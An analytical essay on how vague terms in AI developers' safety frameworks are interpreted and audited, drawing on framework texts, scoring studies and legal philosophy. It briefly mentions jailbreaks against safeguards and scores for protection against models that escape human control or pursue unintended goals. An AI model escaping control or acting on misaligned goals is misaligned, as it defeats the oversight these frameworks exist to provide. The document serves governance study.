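# Vague requirements in AI developers' safety frameworks: how developers interpret them and how that interpretation can be audited

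## What safety frameworks are and how their wording can be vague

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI that automates AI research. The framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most such efforts remain voluntary, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

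A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that bind the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Some commitments are exact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, promises a Risk Report, a written argument about the overall level of risk from the company's models, every three to six months, and anyone can check whether the reports appear on time. Other commitments depend on words like "significantly" or "sufficiently". Someone has to interpret those words before anyone can tell whether the developer kept its commitment, and the developer is the first to do so.

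### Origins and current versions

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

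Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was under way. OpenAI was still using the existing framework's risk levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI also has a public Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, which explains how its practices line up with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of both.

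### The working parts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the basic design of a safety framework as "if-then". If a model turns out to have a certain ability, then the developer adds protection or holds the model back. Such a rule needs five parts.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for new safeguards or a halt. An evaluation is one or more tests that show how close a model is to the threshold. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as limiting who may use the model, monitoring what they do with it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy). The consequence is what happens if the model crosses the threshold and the safeguards fall short. The framework must also have a decision-maker, a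 person or committee with authority to decide what the tests showed and whether the model may go ahead.

By METR's count, all twelve frameworks described safeguards on deployment, nine had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers usually have a second threshold. Once a model has the dangerous ability, they ask whether releasing it with safeguards in place is acceptable. The wording tends to be loosest here. In the phrases the Forum collected from its members, only an adverb indicates how well the safeguards must work: OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms.

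Although the frameworks look similar, they differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. Anthropic dropped this kind of automatic rule in February 2026. Its current policy recommends that the whole industry make "a strong argument" at each threshold that the risk is contained, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. It promises to delay its own models only in certain scenarios that depend on what competitors do. Its unconditional commitments are mainly procedural. It will publish its analysis of the risks and explain why it went ahead.

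Anthropic gives its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. It also openly assigns the officer "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Google DeepMind (2025) describes an assessment that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

### From a test result to a release

Suppose OpenAI tests a new model on twenty volunteers with some training in biology. Four of them produce a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure using only a search engine, and eleven do so using the model. Under the relevant clause, which METR reproduces, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. Before the model is released, somebody has to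 settle at least five questions about how the clause applies to these results.

1. Does the test measure what the threshold describes? The framework explains "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which may or may not fit these volunteers. A search engine of 2026 is not a tool of 2021. A plan on paper is some distance from a weapon. The testers may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do.
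2. Is the difference "meaningful"? Seven extra successes out of twenty is a number, and the framework gives no number to compare it with.
3. If the model is at the High level, when do the safeguards have to be ready? They must be in place before the model is "deployed", so someone has to say whether use by the company's own staff counts.
4. Do the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk? Suppose hired attackers get past the filters in three attempts out of a thousand. Whether that is sufficient depends on how many attackers there will be and how much harm one success could do, and finally on how much risk the company will accept.
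5. Who has to agree? OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also approves the accounts of possible harm on which the thresholds rest. Somebody decides whether this case goes there.

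The order of the questions matters because if a company reads "meaningful" narrowly at the second step, the safeguard duties tied to the High level never arise, however strictly it would have read them. If the company instead decides that a model meets the threshold, the later steps follow. For example, when OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it announced in the same passage of *Path to Astra* that the model required stronger safeguards.

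Developers have reasons for keeping wording flexible. Anthropic reports that it found lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of failed components, while AI developers mostly have to describe harms qualitatively because those harms have little or no history. A precise threshold in the wrong place would be easy to apply but do little good. Knowing these reasons, however, does not help a reader work out what the flexible wording requires.

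### Five sources of uncertainty

Quite different problems can leave a reader unsure what a framework requires, and they need different remedies, although people commonly call all such language "vague".

In the strict sense, a term is vague if it has borderline cases that the wording does not settle. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. A model that saves such a person a few hours of research presumably does not meet the threshold, while one that turns near-certain failure into probable success does. Two careful readers with the same test results could disagree about cases in between, and running the tests again would not help them. Settling the disagreement would take a cut-off or a set of agreed examples. Anthropic illustrates "basic technical backgrounds" with an undergraduate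 degree in science or engineering, and elsewhere defines "competitive costs" as costs within a factor of five, but it neither illustrates nor defines "significantly".

An ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. One part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether progress has doubled compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed" without significant help from AI. The phrase "without significant help from AI" could apply to both rates or only to the fastest observed one. Suppose that progress on some index would run at 10 points a year without AI, that it has never run faster than that unaided, and that the company expects 15 with the tools it already has. The doubling then begins at 20 points on the first reading and 30 on the second. The first reading is better, because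 the clause also counts a doubling that the company merely expects, and nobody can coherently expect twice what they expect, but readers have to work that out themselves. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar problem in an earlier wording of this threshold, which readers could take to mean either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled productivity of researchers. It rewrote the sentence to exclude the second meaning. The company now concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into checkpoints that someone can observe and score.

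Some wording is clear but creates no obligation. If Anthropic substantiates an internal report that it broke its policy, and the breach involves a material safety risk, it will notify its board and "may provide public notice". The word "may" leaves the company free to tell the public or not. Phrases like "as appropriate" work in much the same way, but suggest that the step would be right in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's web page on its policy, provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". Such clauses give the developer discretion, and whether it has any duty to use that discretion well is a separate question.

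Other commitments refer to measures that do not exist yet. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. Readers cannot interpret such a commitment until the developer fills in the content, which it will do knowing which model is waiting for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* took a comparable position on training in September 2026. It called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues and offered initial guidelines, but said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

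The last source of vagueness is the word that triggers a duty, which a framework may not define. Duties often begin with such a word, but it is easy to overlook because it seems only to set the timing. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that it has an "internally deployed model" whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define internal deployment, which could include five engineers trying out a model for a week or only routine use across the company. For its own purposes, OpenAI counts training, testing and use inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as "research", and internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. Another developer could draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic's 30 days also run from the company's own determination, so a slow determination postpones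 the deadline.

### Compliance review and adequacy review

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer does what its framework says (a compliance review) or whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is good enough to contain the risk (an adequacy review).

A developer can breach its safety framework with little effect on safety. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had ended. This was a compliance failure, but Anthropic judged its effect on safety to be minimal, which seems right for such a short delay. It is more worrying that a developer with undemanding thresholds could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model.

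Anthropic provides for both kinds of review. Roughly once a year, it commissions a third party to check its main procedural commitments, focusing on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside experts may review a Risk Report and comment publicly on the strength of its reasoning, any key claims they disagree with, and ways to reduce the risks further. The policy requires this second review either when the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, asks for one.

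Compliance is easy to review separately from adequacy when the commitment is to "share the report with at least 200 employees", but not when it is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The reviewer can confirm that the safeguards exist, that somebody tested them and that the right people signed. To find that the developer complied, however, the reviewer must also decide how much remaining risk is too much, which is the central question of an adequacy review. A reviewer who adopts the developer's reading of "sufficiently" will find compliance whenever the developer believed its safeguards were good enough, and a developer that releases a model will nearly always say it believed that. If the reviewer applies a stricter reading instead, they are judging adequacy in what is meant to be a compliance review, and the developer can fairly object that it never promised to meet the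 reviewer's standard.

The other sources of uncertainty also complicate this division. If a sentence is ambiguous, a reviewer may have to report a verdict for each reading. If a clause is optional, the developer complies whatever it does, so the reviewer can only usefully assess whether its choice was a good one. If the developer has not yet specified a measure, the reviewer has nothing to compare its conduct with. And if a trigger such as "deployed" is undefined, a developer can read it so narrowly that its duty to build a safeguard has not yet begun, and can then pass a compliance review without having built it.

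## How much the published frameworks leave to the developer

Researchers have tried to measure how much the frameworks leave open, usually by scoring or classifying the published texts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) covers all twelve developers that had published a framework and examines what each document commits the company to do. The team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

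### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The team took its criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes stating how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. Zero means the framework never mentions the topic. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

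Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers then combined the best score any developer had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. Each of its provisions already appeared in some company's framework, which suggests that many of the gaps are a matter of choice. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to deliver it.

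The scores measure a developer's discretion only indirectly. A framework can lose points for omitting a topic, describing it thinly or using optional wording, and the standard is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% does not mean that the developer is free to do as it likes in the other 82% of cases. Where a framework omits a topic, however, the developer has full discretion. The scores also depend on judgment, because some cases fall on the border between labels such as "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%). The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see where they disagree. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

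Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. They typically used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what would be meaningful. One exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which describes a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No developer scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

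### Pauses, safeguards, competitors and the last word

Most developers hedge what is probably the most consequential commitment a framework can contain, a promise to halt when their safeguards fall short. Eight of the twelve scored 25% or less on this commitment, and the best score was 50%, shared by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so the company decides both whether a risk meets that description and whether to act on it. OpenAI committed more firmly to "halt further development" at its Critical level, but did not address withdrawing a model it had already released.

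Developers also put off saying what their safeguards will be. Google DeepMind promised "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for models at its High level without committing to any. The frameworks were more specific about protecting model weights from theft. Amazon scored 74% there, with nearly three pages of detail that included the encryption standards it uses. No developer scored more than 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, while AI deployment safety has no such precedent. Scores were lowest for protection against a model that escapes human control, with a median of 6%.

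Several frameworks tie their requirements to what other companies do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If a competitor already sells a model that can do the same thing, Meta's next model may not meet the threshold, however dangerous it is. Anthropic's framework at the time said that if another developer had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Clauses like these could let standards slide across the industry, because each company that relaxes lowers the baseline for the rest. The developers' answer is that a fixed threshold could penalise a careful company while its competitors carry on with weaker protection. An outsider cannot work out what such a clause requires from the framework alone, because that also depends on what competitors' models can do and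 how well those companies protect them.

The frameworks are clearest about who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, for example, leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". But none of the frameworks defines acceptable risk well, so readers know much less about how much risk the decision-makers would accept. Few frameworks provide for an internal check on the decision. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

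### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

While Stelling's team compared twelve documents, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read one of them closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which psychologists first used to study what actions an object makes possible for a particular person. For example, a football makes a game possible, but only for people who can find it and know how to play. Researchers have since applied the theory to policies. Coggins and colleagues sort a text's effects on its readers into a few classes. The strongest are "demand" and "refuse", because nobody can work around them.

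| Class | Meaning | Example in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Makes an action unavoidable | None among the clauses analysed |
| Request | Asks for an action that someone could still avoid | A board committee oversees leadership's decisions |
| Encourage or discourage | Makes an action more or less likely | Dropping the "medium" risk level encourages release of models at that level |
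| Allow | Leaves an action open | Leadership can reject the safety group's recommendations |
| Refuse | Rules an action out | The safety group cannot block a decision by withholding its view |

The researchers applied the scheme to three parties: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They found requests and permissions but no demands, and the only refusal in their tables restrains the safety group. The framework says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The researchers concluded that the framework does not guarantee that OpenAI will carry out any risk mitigation.

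This conclusion is correct in a narrow sense. One of the researchers' reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning no voluntary policy could demand anything, so the absence of demands is little evidence that OpenAI's framework is looser than other developers'. Some of the classifications are also debatable. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational role. Coggins and colleagues read the removal as encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities, but "allow" seems to fit just as well.

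The finding about the chief executive is more informative because OpenAI could have written those clauses differently. For example, it could have required the safety group to agree before release, or the board to approve every exception. Instead, the clauses let leadership overrule its safety advisers and leave the board to step in "where necessary".

A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must assess that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Anyone can check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but OpenAI itself judges whether the increase in risk is meaningful. Coggins and colleagues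 count this clause as making it easier to release dangerous capabilities. It does, but the conditions make it much narrower than an unqualified "may".

The two studies differ most visibly on board oversight. Stelling's team gave OpenAI 90% for it because the framework names a committee, gives it access to information, and says the board may reverse a decision. Coggins's team classed the same provisions as requests because nothing forces the board to use its powers. These findings are compatible, since Stelling's team gave credit for describing a mechanism, while Coggins's team considered whether the mechanism has to operate. OpenAI could therefore rank second among twelve developers in Stelling's study while guaranteeing nothing according to Coggins's.

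### Texts and conduct

Neither method can show what a company does. A developer would score well for detailed promises that it ignores, and badly for a short public document even if its internal procedures are thorough. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published account of a model's testing) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The analysis of OpenAI's framework shows that the chief executive may overrule the safety group, but it cannot show whether this has happened. It also left out OpenAI's other policies and did not systematically examine the relevant law, either of which could restrict a choice that the framework leaves open.

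Finding out how developers actually behave requires looking inside the companies, and few outsiders have done so. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe external assessments of compliance as limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists. They add that several analyses question the frameworks' clarity and scope, and that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. A study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies found that they had kept some commitments much better than others, so good compliance with the frameworks should not be assumed.

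Developers can also use their discretion in favor of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold. A company that wanted to read its threshold narrowly could have waited for proof that its model had crossed it.

All of these assessments used 2025 versions of the frameworks. Stelling's team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the same versions that the international report lists. Both companies have since replaced them, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not apply to its current policy. That policy drops the old promise to pause, so it would presumably score lower on the criterion about pausing, though Anthropic's Risk Reports might raise its score on others. Both studies assessed the second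 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had not replaced as of August 2026, so those findings are still current as of that date.

### The case for rough commitments

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that this vagueness is worth accepting at this stage, despite its drawbacks. He first pointed out that the risks from AI are much broader and harder to pin down than those regulated in older industries. The American nuclear regulator can quantify risk because it concentrates on a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor core. Drug regulators ask for studies of a medicine's effects on indicators chosen in advance.

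Karnofsky took biological and chemical weapons as an example. To set a well-founded threshold, a developer would need to know which steps of making a weapon AI can help with, which people it would help and by how much, what tests would reveal that a model has this ability, and what would stop someone stealing the model. The worry is about future systems, which have no track record, so there may be no solid answers until models that clearly pose the danger exist. Karnofsky thought mature risk management could take decades, as it had in other industries.

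If so, waiting for maturity would mean either halting AI development for decades, which seems unrealistic, or letting it continue without any safety rules, which could mean accepting a great deal of risk. Karnofsky instead proposed treating a safety framework as "a sort of minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a basic first version that a company releases early and improves with use. Such commitments would often be vague and poorly justified at first. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve their open questions.

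When Google DeepMind announced its first framework in 2024, it called the document "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly". A later version set no criteria for acceptable risk for its thresholds on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend), because those thresholds were still exploratory. Cohere left the risk of AI systems acting autonomously out of its framework, partly because it considered the research on that risk immature.

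These are reasonable points, and Karnofsky's argument can now be tested, nearly two years later. Developers have revised their frameworks fairly often. Anthropic reached version 3.4 in less than three years and Google DeepMind reached 3.1 in less than two, though OpenAI has published only two versions since December 2023.

The record on resolving open questions is worse, despite some successes. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research to remove an unintended reading, as described earlier, but still finds the threshold hard to apply. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling's team was working, and both frameworks became less specific in places. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling of the rates seen from 2020 to 2024 as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI research, while version 3.0 compares it with "historical rates" and gives no figure. xAI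 replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither gave a clear justification. *Silent Revision* (2026) traces individual commitments from version to version and records which changes the developer announced.

Three companies are too few to refute Karnofsky, who never promised that iteration would work by itself, but they do point to a weakness in the comparison with software. When a company releases an unfinished product, users quickly find its faults. A vague commitment produces much less of this feedback because people cannot easily tell when the company has broken it. A company can revise such a clause many times without learning whether it works.

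The argument from immaturity, that developers are vague because nobody yet knows good practice, also explains some vague provisions better than others. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the median and the best published provisions was smallest for risk analysis, at 17% against 39%, which fits the idea that nobody has worked out how to do it well. The gap was largest for governance, at 20% against 75%, although banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees and internal auditors. If immaturity were the only cause, the gap should be smallest in areas like governance, where good practice is well known. It is also hard to attribute one of xAI's changes to missing science. In February 2025 the company committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and by August it had changed this to "we may notify".

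## Whether developer judgment is a duty, a permission or a missing requirement

Suppose a developer has promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and an outsider complains that the safeguards on its new model are too weak. The developer could reply that "sufficiently" is too vague to require anything in particular. It could reply that the clause rules out reckless choices but leaves the rest to the company, and that this choice was not reckless. Or it could accept that it had a duty to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and argue that it judged well.

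Each reply depends on a different view of what a vague clause requires of the developer. On the **no-requirement reading**, no choice can breach the clause. On the **limits reading**, the clause rules out some choices but does not govern how the developer chooses among the rest. On the **duty reading**, the developer has to judge well, so the judgment itself can be wrong.

Legal philosophers have argued over versions of these positions since the 1950s, because judges and officials constantly have to apply words like "reasonable" and "fair". Most of these philosophers were writing about courts, and their arguments do not always apply to a voluntary safety framework, which has no court to interpret it.

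### Dworkin's sergeant

In *The Model of Rules*, the philosopher Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as the area that surrounding restrictions leave open. Therefore, to know how much discretion someone has, we need to know which restrictions apply and who set them.

Dworkin's main example is a sergeant who has to pick men for a patrol. If his lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men, he may find it hard to tell who they are, since one man may have served longer while another has seen more combat. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense, because the sergeant needs judgment to follow the order. He would still disobey it if he took a recruit who arrived last week. But if the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because the order contains no standard for choosing among the men.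 People can still call his choice stupid or careless, but they cannot call it disobedience as long as he takes five.

Under the duty reading, a developer is like the sergeant who must find his most experienced men, and under the limits reading, it is like the sergeant who may take any five. The no-requirement reading needs a third case, in which a lieutenant tells the sergeant that he may take some men if he likes.

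Dworkin identified another kind of discretion, the authority to have the last word. A baseball umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached second base first, and no other official can overrule him. Someone with this final discretion can still be bound by a strict standard. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership final discretion over releases, and Anthropic's gives it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. We can't tell from either arrangement alone whether those people have to apply a standard.

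H. L. A. Hart, the British philosopher whose theory Dworkin was attacking, had already explained how a ruling can be final and still be wrong. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a game whose players keep the score themselves and then appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule has not changed, and his job is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer cannot make a mistake.

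### The breach test

A clause has content if some conceivable conduct would breach it, and testing for this helps to tell the readings apart. The test is to imagine the developer doing the worst thing the clause might forbid and ask whether a fair reader would have to call it a breach. The conduct need not be likely, and it can include how the developer made its decision as well as what it did.

If nothing would count as a breach of a clause, the no-requirement reading of that clause is correct. If a breach is possible, the limits and duty readings can be distinguished by comparing two developers that release the same model with the same safeguards, one after weeks of analysis and the other because it had already announced a launch date. Under the limits reading, only the choice matters, so both must get the same verdict. Under the duty reading, the second developer may have breached the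 clause even though the first did not.

Hart reasoned similarly about laws that require an industry to charge a "fair rate". Such a law does not specify the rate, but everyone knows from the start that some rates are unfair, such as one so high that it exploits the public's need for a vital service. Hart added that such extremes "are not likely to be met in practice" and that the difficult cases lie between them. The breach test is therefore easy to pass, and a clause that passes may offer little protection if it excludes only conduct that no developer would consider.

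### Clauses that require nothing

The no-requirement reading is most plausible when a framework is silent or offers an option, and the logic of permission explains why. Georg Henrik von Wright, a philosopher who helped found the modern logic of norms, used permission as the only undefined concept in *Deontic Logic* (1951). If P(A) means that act A is permitted, then A is forbidden when ¬P(A) holds, and obligatory when ¬P(¬A) holds, because not doing A is then forbidden. Every act is therefore either permitted or forbidden.

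This is too simple for a text whose drafters may never have considered a given act. Von Wright later distinguished weak from strong permission. Ogleznev explains that a weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission requires a norm that explicitly permits the act. When a system of norms has gaps, an act can be weakly permitted without being strongly permitted.

*Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, defines a gap as a case for which a system of norms gives no solution, meaning that it does not make the act in question obligatory, forbidden or permitted. To find gaps, they first list the properties that matter to the question. If there are *n* properties, each of which can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible cases. They then check whether the system gives a solution for each case.

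OpenAI's framework, for example, says that if a model reaches the Critical level while still in development, OpenAI must halt further development until the safeguards are good enough. But Stelling and colleagues found that the framework did not address withdrawing a model after release, which leaves a gap on whether OpenAI must withdraw a released model at the Critical level. OpenAI has a weak permission to leave such a model available, because no clause on withdrawal forbids it, but it has not given itself a strong permission to do so.

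Philosophers disagree about whether silence of this kind leaves a gap. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that it does not, because the law permits whatever it gives no reason against. Bulygin objected that this is only weak permission, and that only explicit permissions can close a normative system. *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos* (Spector, 2013) defends Raz against this objection. Bulygin's view is more useful for reviewing a safety framework. Reporting that OpenAI has no rule on withdrawal tells readers more than reporting that OpenAI may keep the model available, which suggests that the company considered the matter.

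The no-requirement reading is harder to extend to vague words. The best argument for doing so is that the developer makes the final decision about what "sufficiently" means and will never rule against itself. Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly, who held that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver. If Hoadly was right, a clause that only the developer can interpret requires whatever the developer wants.

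One reply, from Hart, is that a final decision can still be wrong, as with the scorer and the batsman. Another comes from Alchourrón and Bulygin, who called vagueness a gap of recognition rather than a missing norm. In such a gap, the system provides a solution for a general type of case, but it is unclear whether the case at hand belongs to that type. For example, a clause that requires safeguards for models that give "meaningful" help with weapons covers all such models, but we may be unsure whether a particular model is one of them.

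These replies are correct about what the clause means, but Hart's scorer does not play for either team, and spectators can see the game he is scoring. A developer has a stake in how its own threshold is interpreted, and when it keeps the test results private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has interpreted the threshold correctly. The clause still requires something, but in practice it may restrain the developer little more than an optional clause would.

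### Limits with free choice inside them

According to Hart, every general rule is clear in some cases and open in others. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly applies to a car, but it is uncertain whether it applies to bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this open texture and thought no drafter could eliminate it, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. His example is a toy car with an electric motor. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet, but they never weighed it against the pleasure of children who drive toy cars. Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to weigh the two for the first time, and Hart calls the conclusion "in effect a choice".

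Developers are in the same position. Suppose a company sets a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research. Two years later, it has a model that triples the number of experiments its staff can run but barely changes the rate of useful discoveries. The company never decided whether that should count as a great speedup. On the limits reading, it is allowed to classify the model as either above or below the threshold.

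Leaving such choices for later can be sensible. Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, which get their content before people act, with standards, which get it afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Either way, someone has to work out which speeds are dangerous. With a rule, the lawmaker does this work once, at the start, which is worthwhile if the same situation will arise thousands of times. When situations are rare and varied, it can take less work to consider only those that occur. A developer makes few major release decisions each year, and its models keep changing, so Kaplow's analysis gives some support to vague thresholds.

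Kaplow also pointed out that whether a law is a rule or a standard is separate from how complex it is. Amazon's pages of detail on security, for example, are closer to a complex rule than to a standard.

However, in Kaplow's analysis someone other than the motorist decides, after the event, whether the speed was excessive. An outside body also decides in the two techniques that Hart described for areas too varied for fixed rules. In one, a legislature sets a broad standard such as "safe systems of work", and an administrative body then specifies what it means for each industry, perhaps after hearing arguments. In the other, people have to take reasonable care, and a court can decide afterwards that they failed. A voluntary framework usually sets a standard but has no outside body to interpret it. The developer decides what the standard means, often before anyone else knows that there is a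 case to decide.

One objection to the limits reading is that the limits are vague too, but a reviewer can still recognise cases that lie well beyond them. For example, a reviewer could judge that a fourfold increase in the pace of research is plainly "substantial" and that a 2% increase plainly is not, without knowing exactly where the plain cases end.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, raised a more serious objection in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to an earlier version of Hart's argument. He argued that readers ask what a provision as a whole is meant to achieve, rather than beginning with standard instances of individual words. He imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man is waiting for a delayed train and has nodded off sitting upright. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The law seems to be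 aimed at the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

The word "deployed" raises the same problem. A company that lets three thousand employees use a new model without restrictions has not released a product, so in one ordinary sense it has not deployed the model. But if the clause is meant to ensure that safeguards are ready before many people can use a dangerous model, this seems to be the kind of case it was written for. A supervised demonstration to one customer on a locked laptop may fit the word better but matter less to that purpose. If Fuller is right, a reviewer who looks for the plain cases of each word may put the limits in the wrong place.

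Hart could reply that ordinary meaning is valuable because people can apply it without asking an official what the rule is for. Outsiders who read a framework are in a similar position, since they often can't ask its drafters. Hart also thought that, in borderline cases, whether a new case is close enough to the plain ones depends partly on the aims we can attribute to the rule. But this concession creates a difficulty for the limits reading. If a clause has a purpose, some choices within its limits serve that purpose better than others, and the limits reading gives us no way to call a poor choice a failure to follow the clause.

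### A duty to judge well

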